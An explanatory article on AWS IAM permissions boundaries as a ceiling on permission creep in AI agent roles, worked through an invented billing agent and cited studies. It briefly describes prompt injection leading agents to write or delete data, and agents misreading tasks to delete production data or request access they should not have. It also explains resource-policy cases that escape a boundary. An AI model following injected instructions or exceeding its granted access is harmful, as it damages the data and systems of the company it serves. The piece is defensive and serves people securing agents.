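# Permissions boundaries as a limit on how far an AI agent's cloud permissions can grow

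## Roles, policies and permissions boundaries

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud platform, from which companies rent storage, databases and servers. Its Identity and Access Management (IAM) service checks each request against a company's rules about who may do what in its account. A permissions boundary is an IAM setting that limits the permissions an identity can receive through its own policies, even if someone adds to those policies later. AWS introduced boundaries in 2018 with human developers in mind, and it now recommends them for AI agents too. An agent here means a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, without a person approving each one. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that reads a file or issues a refund.

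### From a tool call to a request

Suppose a company runs a billing-support agent that answers customers' questions about their invoices. At first it has a single tool, which fetches an invoice from a bucket (a storage container in Amazon S3, the AWS file-storage service). A customer writes to ask why she paid twice in March. The language model produces structured text that names the tool and gives an invoice number. Ordinary program code around the model then runs the tool's function, which sends AWS a request to read one file in the bucket. The code returns the file's contents to the model as text. The model may then call the tool again, perhaps for the February invoice, or write its reply. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, similarly describe agentic computing as a model calling tools in a loop on a user's behalf.

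The function needs credentials before AWS will act on its request, and an agent's credentials normally come from a role. AWS's *IAM roles* defines a role as an identity with its own permissions that does not belong to any one person. It has no password or permanent keys. Software "assumes" the role, receives temporary credentials for a session, and has the role's permissions until the session ends. On Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for running agents, developers choose a role when they set up the agent, and according to AWS that role's permissions apply to everything the agent does. The agent's tools therefore share one set of permissions unless someone separates them. If the example billing agent gains a second tool that writes to a database, its role needs permission to write, and the role keeps that permission while the invoice tool is running.

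AWS's *How IAM works* lists what a request contains: the action, the resource, the principal (the identity making the request, here the role) and surrounding data such as the time and network address. IAM compares these with the policies that apply. The list doesn't include the customer's message or the model's reason for calling the tool. IAM can stop the role from reading a particular bucket, but it can't distinguish a sensible reading of an invoice from a pointless one.

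### What a policy contains

Most policies are documents in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and each consists of one or more statements. The billing agent's first permission (again invented) might look like this:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": { "aws:PrincipalTag/team": "billing" }
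  }
}
```

The effect is either Allow or Deny. The action here is reading a stored file, and the resource is every file in the bucket "example-invoices". The optional condition requires the role to have a label marking it as the billing team's. The action, resource and any condition must all match the request. AWS's *Processing the request context* gives a similar example, a statement that allows principals labelled with department 123 to create one named bucket. The statement matches a request from one of those principals to create that bucket, but not a request to delete it, or a request to create it from a principal labelled with department 321 or with no label.

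By default, IAM refuses any request that no statement allows, which is called an implicit deny. A statement with the effect Deny produces an explicit deny, which overrides any Allow in any policy. If a role has several statements or policies, AWS combines them with a logical OR, so one matching Allow is enough to grant the request. Adding an Allow statement can therefore widen what a role may do but never narrow it.

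A policy that somebody attaches to a role in order to grant it permissions is a permissions policy. (AWS's own term is "identity-based policy".)

### The boundary and the basic rule

A permissions boundary has the same format as a permissions policy, with the same elements (effects, actions and resources), so the text alone may not show which of the two a document is. An administrator creates a boundary by assigning a managed policy, meaning a stand-alone policy that can serve several identities, as the boundary of a role or user. The boundary itself grants no permissions. According to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, it sets the maximum that a permissions policy can grant, and the identity can perform only those actions that both its permissions policies and its boundary allow. A role's effective permissions are what it can do once IAM has taken every applicable policy into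 account.

AWS illustrates the rule with a user named Shirley, who should manage only S3, the monitoring service CloudWatch and the server-rental service EC2. (A user is an IAM identity for one person or program; the rule works the same way for a role.) Her boundary allows every action in those three services. Her only permissions policy allows `iam:CreateUser`, the action that creates a new user in the account. She can't create a user, because her boundary doesn't allow IAM actions. She also can't use S3, CloudWatch or EC2, because a boundary doesn't grant permissions and her policy doesn't cover those services, so she can do nothing in AWS.

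| Shirley's request | Permissions policy | Boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a user | Allows | Does not allow | Refused |
| List the files in an S3 bucket | Does not allow | Allows | Refused |
| List the files, after an administrator adds a policy for it | Allows | Allows | Allowed |

The same thing in symbols: let P₁ to Pₙ be the sets of requests that a role's permissions policies allow, and B the set that its boundary allows. If no other kind of policy applies, then

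effective permissions = (P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ) ∩ B,

less anything that a Deny statement forbids. A further policy can enlarge the part in brackets. It cannot enlarge B, and so the result stays inside B however many policies pile up. The rule has exceptions, chiefly for some permissions that come from a policy on the resource itself.

### The purpose for which AWS made boundaries

AWS (2018) announced permissions boundaries on 12 July 2018 as a way to delegate permissions management to "trusted employees". Nearly every application on AWS needs a role. According to AWS's *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries*, central security teams often created these roles for the whole company, which became a bottleneck as requests multiplied. With hundreds of applications moving to the cloud, the central team also lacked the context to know what each one needed.

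The obvious remedy was to let developers create their own roles, but a developer who can create a role and attach any policy to it can attach the administrator's policy, by accident or on purpose, and so gain full access to the account. A permissions boundary removes most of that risk. The central team writes the boundary once and lets developers create roles only if each role has it attached.

*Delegate permission management to developers by using IAM permissions boundaries*, the AWS blog post that accompanied the launch, gives an example using DynamoDB, an AWS database service. The administrator's boundary limits a role to putting, updating and deleting items in DynamoDB tables in the Frankfurt region. The developer's policy allows every DynamoDB action, but only on his application's table. The resulting role can only put, update and delete items in that table, because the boundary limits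 the actions and the policy limits the tables. The developer could set this up without waiting for approval or telling the administrator which table the application used.

This division of labour carries over to agents. The engineers who give an agent new tools can write its permissions policies, while someone else controls the boundary.

### Least privilege when the program is an agent

The usual standard for how much permission a role should have is the principle of least privilege. It is one of eight design principles for protecting stored information that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that an accident or error then does less damage. They added that if somebody misuses a privilege,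 investigators have fewer programs to examine.

A developer of conventional software can get reasonably close to least privilege by reading the source code, listing the calls it makes to AWS and granting those. For an agent, as AWS points out in its 2026 guidance on agents' access to its services, analysis of the code shows which tools are available but not which of them the agent will call, or on what. The model determines that at run time. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose user tells it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open the issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything. The least set of privileges changes with the request, so nobody could have specified it in advance. A role with fixed policies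 needs enough permissions for every task the agent may receive, which is more than most single tasks require.

The text an agent reads can also change what it does. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that reaches the model, such as a web page or a customer's email, and the model follows them. An agent meant only to query DynamoDB tables might then write to them or delete data from them. Filtering out such instructions is hard because agents are supposed to take direction from what they read. A tool's documentation changes how an agent behaves, and an agent summarising one GitLab issue may be right to read another issue that the first depends on. Christodorescu and colleagues consider separating harmful from useful instructions an open research problem. Even without an attacker, an agent that clears out temporary files could mistake production data for temporary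 data and delete it.

An agent may make calls to AWS that no person has approved. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act on a user's request from agents started by a schedule, an alarm or another agent, with no user involved. Even a user who made the original request may never see the individual calls to AWS that follow from it. Human administrators often hold far broader permissions than their work requires, which is tolerable because they use judgement about what to delete and when. An agent with the same role has the same permissions without that judgement, and it can make thousands of calls in a few seconds.

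AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* concludes that limits on an agent belong outside the model, in deterministic controls, because prompt injection can override instructions in a prompt. AWS sells such controls and so has an interest in this conclusion, but Christodorescu and colleagues, who work mostly at universities and at Google, make a similar case for combining models with deterministic enforcement. They argue that a safeguard that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and an attacker can exploit those failures. A permissions boundary is a deterministic control outside the model, since IAM checks the agent's requests against it and no wording in the agent's input can alter that check. However, the boundary does not change with the agent's task, which is their other concern, so it can only coarsely approximate least privilege.

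### Permission creep and a limit set in advance

Permission creep is the gradual growth of a role's permissions beyond what its work needs. It is an old problem with human staff and ordinary software. Agents are prone to it because developers keep giving them new tools, each with its own permissions, and seldom remove the old permissions. An agent that began with read-only access can end up able to write and delete data across several services.

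AWS's guidance for agent builders, *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, recommends a permissions boundary on every agent role, as a ceiling that holds "even if the agent's policies are modified". The main reason to set the boundary when the role is created is that an engineer who later adds a seventh tool is thinking only about that tool, and the permission it needs may well be reasonable on its own. Whoever sets the boundary at the start has to decide what the role should never be able to do, and can decide it before there is a broken tool and a deadline. The limit then applies even if nobody notices that the seventh grant was one too many, although an administrator with the right permissions can still change or remove the boundary.

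Suppose the company in the invented example sets a boundary on the billing-support agent's role when it creates the role, allowing the role to read from S3 buckets but not delete from them. Eight months later, a new tool fails with an access error, and an engineer in a hurry attaches a policy that allows every S3 action on every bucket. The role can now read buckets unrelated to billing, because the boundary allows reads, but it still cannot delete invoices.

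## How an agent's role gains permissions as tools are added

Roles tend to grow because an engineer can add a permission for a new tool in a minute, but may need days to work out a year later whether anything still depends on it. The invented billing-support agent shows how this can happen over twelve months. In this version of the example, the company sets no permissions boundary, so the hurried S3 grant described above takes full effect when an engineer adds it in month 5.

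### One role for every tool

The agent goes live with three tools. The invoice tool needs `s3:GetObject` on the invoice bucket. An account tool looks up customers in a DynamoDB table and needs `dynamodb:GetItem` to read one record and `dynamodb:Query` to find records by their key. An email tool sends replies through Amazon SES, AWS's email service, and needs `ses:SendEmail`. In month 3 the company adds a refund tool that calls a function on AWS Lambda, a service that runs code on demand, so the role gains `lambda:InvokeFunction` for that function.

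Because the tools share the role, it must hold every permission that any of them needs. After month 3 the role allows five actions, each needed by at least one tool, so there is no permission creep yet. But an attacker who manipulates the agent while it fetches an invoice can use all five actions, even though fetching an invoice requires only one. *MCP-38* (2026) describes the same problem in its catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools.

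Counting actions can understate what the agent is able to do. `lambda:InvokeFunction` is a single action, but the refund function pays out money using its own permissions. Sonrai Security, which sells software for controlling cloud permissions, points out in *AI in AWS* that an agent indirectly gains the abilities of every function it may call.

The gap between one task and the whole role can be large. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a broad access token. It can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. (Agents also sometimes choose a more powerful tool than the task requires, which a later section takes up.)

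Giving each tool its own role would narrow the gap, but developers seldom do the equivalent in ordinary software. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) compared the permissions granted by the policies of 789 open-source Lambda applications with those their code needs. In one, a task manager, five functions share a policy with six database permissions, though each function needs only one, so the function that lists tasks can also delete them. Most of the applications (699) used only a policy shared by all their functions, while 52 used only separate policies for individual functions. The researchers estimated that developers could remove 74% of the permissions in the applications with shared policies and 41% in those with separate ones. Developers who write separate policies may be more careful in general, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

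### Several agents behind one role

A role's permissions grow further when several agents share it. AgentCore Gateway, the AWS service that connects agents to tools and other targets, uses one role per gateway. AWS advises developers to limit that role to the permissions its targets collectively need, and to restrict each target further through its own authentication settings. Even a carefully configured role therefore has the permissions needed for all its targets.

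Reusing an agent for new work has the same effect. The vendor Sonrai Security gives a hypothetical example in which a team builds an agent to answer staff questions about company policies and gives it access to files that include human-resources documents. Weeks later, another team adapts the agent to automate infrastructure work and adds permissions to create and change networks. The role keeps its access to the human-resources documents, so anyone who can call the agent may be able to use it to read those documents or alter the network. Neither team's change is obviously unreasonable, and nothing else in the example is unusual.

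### Broad grants after access errors

In month 5 the billing company adds a report tool that lists the month's invoices and writes a summary file. The tool fails with an access error because it needs two more permissions, `s3:ListBucket` and `s3:PutObject`, but the error doesn't make that obvious to an engineer who is new to S3. Guessing the listing permission's name from the code would also give the wrong answer, because the code lists files with an operation named ListObjectsV2. According to AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon S3*, the action that permits the listing is `s3:ListBucket`. Instead of adding only those two permissions, the team attaches a policy that allows `s3:*`, meaning every S3 action, on all buckets, and the tool works.

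The wildcard `s3:*` includes actions that the report tool doesn't need, such as deleting buckets, replacing a bucket's policy and switching off the setting that blocks public access. Another is `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention`, which lets the role bypass one of the settings that protect files from early deletion.

AWS lists it as a common mistake to respond to an access error by expanding the agent's permissions without first asking whether the agent should have made the request. With ordinary software this question rarely matters, because a refused request nearly always means the developer forgot something. But an agent may have made the request because it misread its task or followed an injected instruction. In that case the refusal was correct, and the new grant removes a working safeguard. AWS says repeated grants of this kind cause "steady privilege creep that no single review catches".

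A broad grant also prevents the errors from which engineers would have learned what permissions later tools need. After month 5, no S3 request from the agent fails because the role's policies lack a permission. If someone changes the email tool to attach a file from another bucket, the change works immediately, and nobody has to record that the tool now depends on S3.

In month 8 the company adds a tool for correcting customers' records. It needs `dynamodb:UpdateItem` on one table. The engineers remember the trouble with the report tool and grant `dynamodb:*` on all tables before anything can fail. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon DynamoDB* lists 79 actions that this wildcard matches, including `dynamodb:DeleteTable`, which deletes a table and everything in it, and `dynamodb:DeleteBackup`. One role can now destroy both the customer records and the backups the company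 would use to restore them.

Grants like these are fairly common in real applications. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found wildcards among the permitted actions in 184 of the 789 applications they studied. In 114 applications, at least one policy allowed every action in a service on every resource, as the billing team's grants do in months 5 and 8.

Some policies also come to grant more permissions without any action by the company. IAM compares a wildcard with the name of the requested action, so `s3:*` will match S3 actions that AWS adds later. AWS can also change the managed policies it maintains. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount that in December 2021 AWS accidentally added `s3:GetObject` to its support service's managed policy, which it had meant to give access only to metadata.

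### Permissions that outlive a test

Developers grant an agent broad permissions during a trial because they don't yet know what it will need and the trial may end quickly. In ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, a co-founder of JumpCloud, which sells identity-management software, describes what often follows. A team connects the agent through an existing service account or key to prove that it is useful. When the trial succeeds, the agent goes into production with the same credentials. It then gets wider permissions for new tasks, and finding out who is responsible for the agent becomes harder. Developers may also copy an existing role's policies because that is faster than writing new ones, according to Sonrai Security's *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used*, and the copy includes any excess permissions in the original.

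Yeboah-Duako and Datta found leftover permissions like these in applications they examined closely. In one restaurant-ordering application with 11 functions, 517 of 570 permissions (counting a permission once for each function that holds it) were for CodeDeploy, an AWS service for releasing software. The running application needed five permissions in all. Another application had 126 permissions for Rekognition, AWS's image-recognition service, but never called it. The researchers attribute such grants to features that developers planned but never built, or built and later removed.

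The billing agent gets its most dangerous permissions this way. In month 10, the engineers test a tool that lets the agent deploy its own Lambda functions. The tool needs `lambda:CreateFunction` and, because every function needs a role to run under, `iam:CreateRole` and `iam:PassRole`. `iam:PassRole` lets the agent assign a role to an AWS service, so that code running there has that role's permissions. For the test, the engineers allow the agent to assign any role in the account that Lambda can use. Nobody narrows the policy when the tool goes into production, so the agent can create a function that runs with a far more powerful role than its own.

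### Permissions that remain after a tool is gone

In month 12 the company retires the report tool. An engineer deletes the function from the agent's code and removes its description from the list of tools given to the model. The permission that the tool used stays in IAM, in a policy that does not mention the tool. *MCP-38* describes the same pattern in MCP servers, the programs through which agents reach tools: the servers request more permissions for new features, and developers do not withdraw those permissions when they drop the features. It presents this as a known type of threat but does not measure how often it happens.

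Nothing prompts anyone to remove permissions that an agent no longer needs. If a developer leaves out a permission that a tool needs, the tool fails, usually on the first day. An unnecessary permission causes no error, and removing it might break something. At the billing company, an engineer who finds `s3:*` in month 12 can see that the report tool is gone, but can't tell from the policy whether the email tool now relies on the same grant. Sonrai Security estimates that finding unused identities takes seconds, while safely removing their permissions takes months of work that most teams never get to. The difficulty is real, although Sonrai sells a product for removing these permissions.

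Access reviews designed for employees don't suit agents well. AWS warns that companies often review agents' access once a year or after an incident, as they do with people, although agents' tools and prompts change much more often. By the time of a review, the reviewer may not be able to tell a permission nobody needs from one the team is keeping for a planned feature. The obvious remedy is to remove unused permissions periodically, as a later section explains.

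### The billing agent after twelve months

The table compares the number of actions the agent's tools need with the number its role allows. The total for S3 is uncertain because Yeboah-Duako and Datta give it as 106 in one passage and 229 in another. The table uses 106.

| Month | Change | Actions needed | Actions granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Invoice, account and email tools | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Refund tool | 5 | 5 |
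| 5 | Report tool, with `s3:*` on all buckets | 7 | 110 |
| 8 | Record-editing tool, with `dynamodb:*` on all tables | 8 | 187 |
| 10 | Deployment tool | 11 | 190 |
| 12 | Report tool retired, grant kept | 9 | 190 |

The two wildcards account for 185 of the 190 actions. If the engineers had granted exactly the actions each new tool needed, the role would hold 11 actions in month 12, and only two of them would be unnecessary.

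These totals count all actions equally, even though `iam:PassRole` on every role is riskier than dozens of DynamoDB actions that only return descriptions of tables. The totals also ignore which resources the actions apply to. At launch the agent can read one bucket and one table, but by month 12 it can read, change or delete the contents of almost every bucket and table in the account, unless another policy prevents it.

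### How much permission goes unused

Yeboah-Duako and Datta, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, conducted the largest recent study with a published method. They collected their 789 applications from GitHub in October 2025, leaving out projects with fewer than 10 stars (users' marks of approval). Their program, PrivLess, reads an application's source code, lists the AWS operations that each function calls, works out which permissions those calls need, and compares them with the policy. On average an application had 683 permissions and needed 2.4. (The paper's introduction gives different averages, 419 and 1.55.) The 184 applications with wildcard actions inflate the average because they hold about 98% of all the permissions counted. The medians, 9 permissions granted and 1 needed, describe a typical application better. By the researchers' count, 47.7% of the applications had more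 permissions than they needed.

PrivLess misses calls made through some third-party libraries, so it may classify a necessary permission as excess. The researchers tested for this by running some applications with reduced policies and traced one broken function to such a mistake. Their sample consists of open-source projects, and nobody knows how many handle real customers' data. The projects are also ordinary applications in which the code determines every call, so the figures show how developers write policies for Lambda and apply to agents only by analogy.

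Vendors take their figures from companies' live systems, but they use a different definition. They count a permission as unused if nobody used it during some period, usually 90 days, so a permission for an annual job counts as unused for most of the year. Sonrai Security found that 92% of identities with sensitive cloud permissions, such as the ability to destroy data, did not use them over 90 days. Machine identities made up 87% of that group. The company gives no sample size. It also reports that 61% of identities were dormant, so a good part of the 92% probably consists of abandoned accounts and roles, which are a different problem from an active role with too many permissions.

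Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications. Oso sells authorisation software and produced the study with Cyera, a data-security company. They found that workers used 4% of their permissions over 90 days. Much of the rest belonged to people who hardly opened the applications. In most applications, only 4% of workers took any action. Workers who took any action used 17% of their permissions. Because the study covers people's permissions, its findings matter for agents mainly where a company lets an agent run under an employee's account.

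Similar figures have circulated for years. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) drew on risk assessments at more than 150 organisations and found that over 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. The 2023 edition reported that 1% of permissions were in use. Microsoft sold software for managing cloud permissions at the time. Parkinson and colleagues cite the 1% figure together with a 2022 study that classified 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that build or test code) as over-privileged. Both figures predate the widespread use of agents and are useful mainly as history.

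### Whose permissions agents use

Most figures on agents themselves come from surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026 and published the results in March. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports how the respondents' organisations identify an agent when it acts. Respondents could give more than one answer.

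| Identity the agent uses | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| An identity for the application or workload | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity of its own | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Not sure | 12% |

An agent that uses a shared account or a person's account has all of that account's permissions from its first day. Just over half of the respondents said that agents inherit access meant for a person or another system at least sometimes (33% sometimes, 19% often). Only 18% said that an agent's own permissions typically determine what it can reach. Most respondents (74%) agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require, but 53% agreed only "somewhat". These answers are opinions, since nobody compared the agents' permissions with their work. Some may not come from experience, because 18% of respondents said their organisations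 used no agents.

JumpCloud surveyed 800 IT leaders in Britain and the United States. Its co-founder writes in ITPro that machine and other non-human identities outnumber employees in 83% of their organisations, and that only 21% have controls to govern them. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) is more relevant to agents on AWS. It reports that 18% of organisations have seriously over-privileged IAM roles that AWS's AI services can assume. Both companies sell security software. Tenable's figure counts organisations with at least one such role and does not show how many of their roles are over-privileged.

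Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP servers listed on MCP Market, a public directory, for calls to sensitive functions of the computer on which a server runs. They found network calls in 1,438 servers (56%), system calls such as starting another program in 1,237 (48%), and file operations in 613 (24%). MCP servers often run on a user's own machine, with little to separate them from the rest of it, so a company that adds one may give it much more access than the tool's description suggests. Some of this access is necessary, since a tool that searches the web has to use the network, and the figures don't show how much is unnecessary. They also don't cover cloud permissions.

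### Evidence that permissions grow over time

Many unused permissions could result from slow growth or from one excessive grant on the first day, and a single measurement can't distinguish the two. The applications that Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied may well have had their wildcards from the start. The leftover CodeDeploy and Rekognition permissions hint that some permissions accumulated over time, but the researchers did not examine earlier versions of the policies. AWS warns that agents' permissions can drift much faster than employees' permissions, but it offers no data.

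In Microsoft's two reports, the share of workload identities (those of applications, scripts and virtual machines) that were inactive doubled to more than 80% between 2021 and 2023, and the share of permissions in use fell from about 5% to 1%. The comparison is rough because the reports may cover different customers. The share in use can also fall without any existing role gaining permissions, if companies create many new identities that they hardly use.

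The evidence that the tools change is better. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers in a public registry, compares the published versions of each server. Half of the servers with more than one version had changed their description, software packages or network addresses between versions. Two in five had done so without changing any identifier, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. A company that approved such a server in March could be running something different in September with the same permissions. Those changes could require new permissions or make old ones unnecessary, but the census did not track permissions.

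None of these works tracks the same agent role over time. To measure permission creep directly, researchers would need the role's policies and the agent's tool list at two or more dates, so that they could separate the growth required by new tools from the rest. The billing company's table has that form, but its numbers are invented.

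## How a boundary changes what a role may do

The role in the invented billing example ended its first year with 190 permitted actions because nothing limited what engineers could grant it. If it had had a suitable permissions boundary from the start, it could have used only seven actions, even with the same grants. This limit comes from IAM's rules for combining policies, which also let a role receive some permissions that its boundary doesn't allow.

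### How IAM evaluates a request

When the agent's code sends a request, IAM gathers every policy that applies and searches all of them for a Deny statement that matches. A single match in any policy is an explicit deny, and IAM refuses the request. If there is no match, IAM looks for permission. AWS (2025) gives the order of these checks for a request within one account:

1. Any resource control policies (RCPs), with which an organisation limits access to the resources in its accounts, must allow the request.
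2. Any service control policies (SCPs), with which an organisation limits the identities in an account, must allow it.
3. A resource-based policy, meaning one attached to a resource such as a storage bucket, may allow it. Sometimes this is enough to make later checks unnecessary.
4. At least one of the role's permissions policies must allow it.
5. The role's permissions boundary, if it has one, must allow it.
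6. A session policy, which software can pass when it starts a temporary session in order to narrow that session, must allow it if there is one.

The rest of this section leaves out RCPs. AWS automatically attaches one that allows everything, and nobody can detach it, so in practice RCPs restrict access only through Deny statements. If there is also no resource-based policy, the order of the remaining checks doesn't affect the result, because the request has to pass all of them.

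Some operations involve several resources, and AWS authorises a request only if the applicable policies allow every part of it. Tenable's *Diving Deeply into IAM Policy Evaluation* (2022), a report on a talk by two AWS engineers, describes a policy that allows starting EC2 servers of only one small type. Starting a server also involves a disk image, a network connection and other resources that have no server type. The policy doesn't allow those, so IAM refuses the whole request. An administrator who put the same condition in a boundary would prevent the role from starting any server.

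### The boundary as an intersection of sets

The basic rule given earlier extends to the other kinds of policy. Leaving resource-based policies aside for now, let

- P be the set of requests that at least one of the role's permissions policies allows,
- B the set that its boundary allows,
- S the set that the session policy allows,
- O the set that the organisation's SCPs allow, and
- D the set that matches a Deny statement in any policy.

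If there is no session policy or SCP, S or O contains every possible request. The role's effective permissions E are then

E = (P ∩ B ∩ S ∩ O) \ D,

where "\ D" means "leaving out everything in D". The members of these sets are whole requests, each with an action, a resource and circumstances such as the time. If a permissions policy allows every S3 action on every bucket, and the boundary allows only reading files in one bucket, the intersection is reading files in that bucket.

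As long as a role gains permissions only through its own policies, its effective permissions are those that both its policies and its boundary allow, so they never exceed the boundary. Attaching another permissions policy doesn't change the boundary, so this is true even if an engineer attaches AdministratorAccess, AWS's ready-made policy for administrators.

The role can still gain permissions inside the boundary. If a new policy allows a set of requests G, the role gains at most G ∩ B, which can be anything from nothing to all of G. Let N be the set of requests the agent's present tools need. The role's unnecessary permissions are E \ N, and since E lies inside B, they lie inside B \ N. This set, B \ N, is the boundary's headroom, meaning the permissions it allows that those tools do not need. A boundary therefore limits permission creep to its headroom, and a boundary that allows everything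 does not limit it at all.

The argument also assumes that B stays the same. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* notes that removing a boundary can increase what an identity may do. Any grants that the boundary had blocked would then take effect at once, including ones that engineers made months earlier and forgot. A later section covers how to stop people and the agent itself from changing or removing the boundary.

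### The billing agent's year with a boundary

Suppose the company in the invented example sets a boundary on the billing agent's role at launch. The boundary allows seven actions, each only on billing resources:

- `s3:GetObject` and `s3:PutObject`, to read and write files in the invoice bucket
- `dynamodb:GetItem`, `dynamodb:Query` and `dynamodb:UpdateItem`, to read, find and change records in the customer table
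- `ses:SendEmail`, to send email from the billing address
- `lambda:InvokeFunction`, to call the refund function

The next section covers how the company might choose these seven. The engineers make the same grants as before, and nobody edits the boundary during the year.

| Month | New grant | Actions granted | Actions effective | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Four actions for three tools | 4 | 4 | All three tools work |
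| 3 | `lambda:InvokeFunction` on the refund function | 5 | 5 | The refund tool works |
| 5 | `s3:*` on all buckets | 110 | 6 | The role gains `s3:PutObject`, but the report tool still fails |
| 8 | `dynamodb:*` on all tables | 187 | 7 | The role gains `dynamodb:UpdateItem`, and the record-editing tool works |
| 10 | `lambda:CreateFunction`, `iam:CreateRole` and `iam:PassRole` | 190 | 7 | The role gains nothing, and the deployment tool fails |
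| 12 | None (report tool retired) | 190 | 7 | `s3:PutObject` remains, although no tool needs it |

The month 5 grant adds 105 actions to the role's policies, and only one of them takes effect. The agent can now write files to the invoice bucket. It can't delete the bucket or turn off the setting that blocks public access, and it can't read any other bucket. (The simpler boundary in the first section did allow reads from every bucket.)

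The report tool also needs `s3:ListBucket` to find the month's invoices, but the boundary doesn't include that action. An engineer who has attached every S3 action to the role will still get an access error, and attaching more permissions won't fix it. She has to ask whoever controls the boundary to decide whether the agent should be able to list invoices. That person may well say yes, but the boundary blocks every action it omits, whether harmless or dangerous, so even a reasonable request causes a delay. The engineer could instead rewrite the tool to get the invoice numbers from the customer table, which the role can already query.

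In month 8 the role gains the one DynamoDB action that the new tool needs, and only on the customer table. It still cannot delete tables or backups. The role now has every permission its boundary allows, so later grants through its own policies have no effect. That includes the month 10 grant, the most dangerous of the year.

After month 12, the role has one effective action that no tool needs, `s3:PutObject`, compared with 181 in the version without a boundary. But the other 183 granted actions are still written in the role's policies. Anyone who reads only those policies will greatly overestimate what the role can do, and removing the boundary would give the role every permission they grant.

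### When a policy on the resource grants access

The owner of a resource can also give a role permissions through a resource-based policy, whose Principal element identifies who may use the resource. Within one account, an Allow in either the permissions policy or the resource-based policy is normally enough, as AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* explains. If the billing company's legal team keeps contracts in its own bucket, for example, it could let the agent read them by editing the bucket's policy, without changing the agent's role.

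Whether the agent's boundary limits that access depends on how the legal team identifies the agent. AWS identifies roles and sessions by Amazon Resource Names (ARNs), and a role's ARN differs from the ARN of a session that uses the role:

```
Role:     arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/billing-agent
Session:  arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/billing-agent/support
```

If the bucket policy names the role, the boundary must also allow the request. The billing agent's boundary covers only the invoice bucket, so IAM won't let the agent read a contract. If the bucket policy names the session instead, the agent can read the contract even though its boundary doesn't allow it. An implicit deny in the boundary therefore limits permissions granted to the role but not those granted directly to the session. The same is true of an implicit deny in a session policy, while an implicit deny in a permissions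 policy limits neither.

The distinction looks arbitrary, but it has an explanation. Tenable recounts how the two AWS engineers, Matt Luttrell and Dan Peebles, described it at an AWS security conference in 2022. Strictly speaking, a role never makes a request. A session of the role does, and IAM evaluates that session as a chain of principals:

```
account --(permissions policy)--> role --(boundary)--> boundary principal --(session policy)--> session
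```

Normally the permissions policy, the boundary and any session policy must each allow a request. When a resource-based policy allows one of the principals in the chain, IAM requires an Allow only from the policies that come after that principal. If the legal team names the whole account, all three are still required. If it names the role, only the boundary and any session policy must allow the request. If it names the session, none of the three needs an Allow. It cannot name the "boundary principal", which exists only inside IAM. Any SCP must allow the request in every case.

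The legal team could also write the bucket policy with a wildcard (`"*"`, meaning everyone) in the Principal element and a condition that the requester's `aws:PrincipalArn` equal the role's ARN. The boundary doesn't limit this grant, because the wildcard matches every principal in the chain, including the session. This version is easier to misread because the condition names the role. AWS documents the exception in its reference page on the Principal element. To make the boundary limit the grant, the team can replace the wildcard with the account's ARN and keep the condition, but the role's permissions policy must then allow the request as well.

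The formula needs two more sets to cover these cases. Let R be the requests that resource-based policies in the account allow by naming the role, and T those they allow by naming the session or by using a wildcard that matches it. Then

E = ((((P ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ T) ∩ O) \ D.

The set T is added after the intersection with B, so the effective permissions lie inside B ∪ T. They are sure to lie inside B only if the boundary allows everything in T. An administrator can check this by searching the account's resource-based policies for Allow statements that name the agent's sessions or have a wildcard principal.

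Statements that name a session are probably uncommon. AWS recommends naming the role instead wherever possible. A session's ARN ends in a name that software supplies when the session starts, and a Principal element can't use a wildcard for part of an ARN, so the statement works only if someone knows the session name in advance. However, an agent's code may well use the same name every time. Wildcard statements with a condition seem more likely to pass review, because the reviewer sees the role's ARN and may assume that the role's boundary applies.

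The exception is wider for an agent that runs as an IAM user. If a resource-based policy in the same account names the user's ordinary ARN, an implicit deny in the user's boundary doesn't limit the grant. A bucket owner would have no reason to name the user any other way. This is one more reason to run agents under roles.

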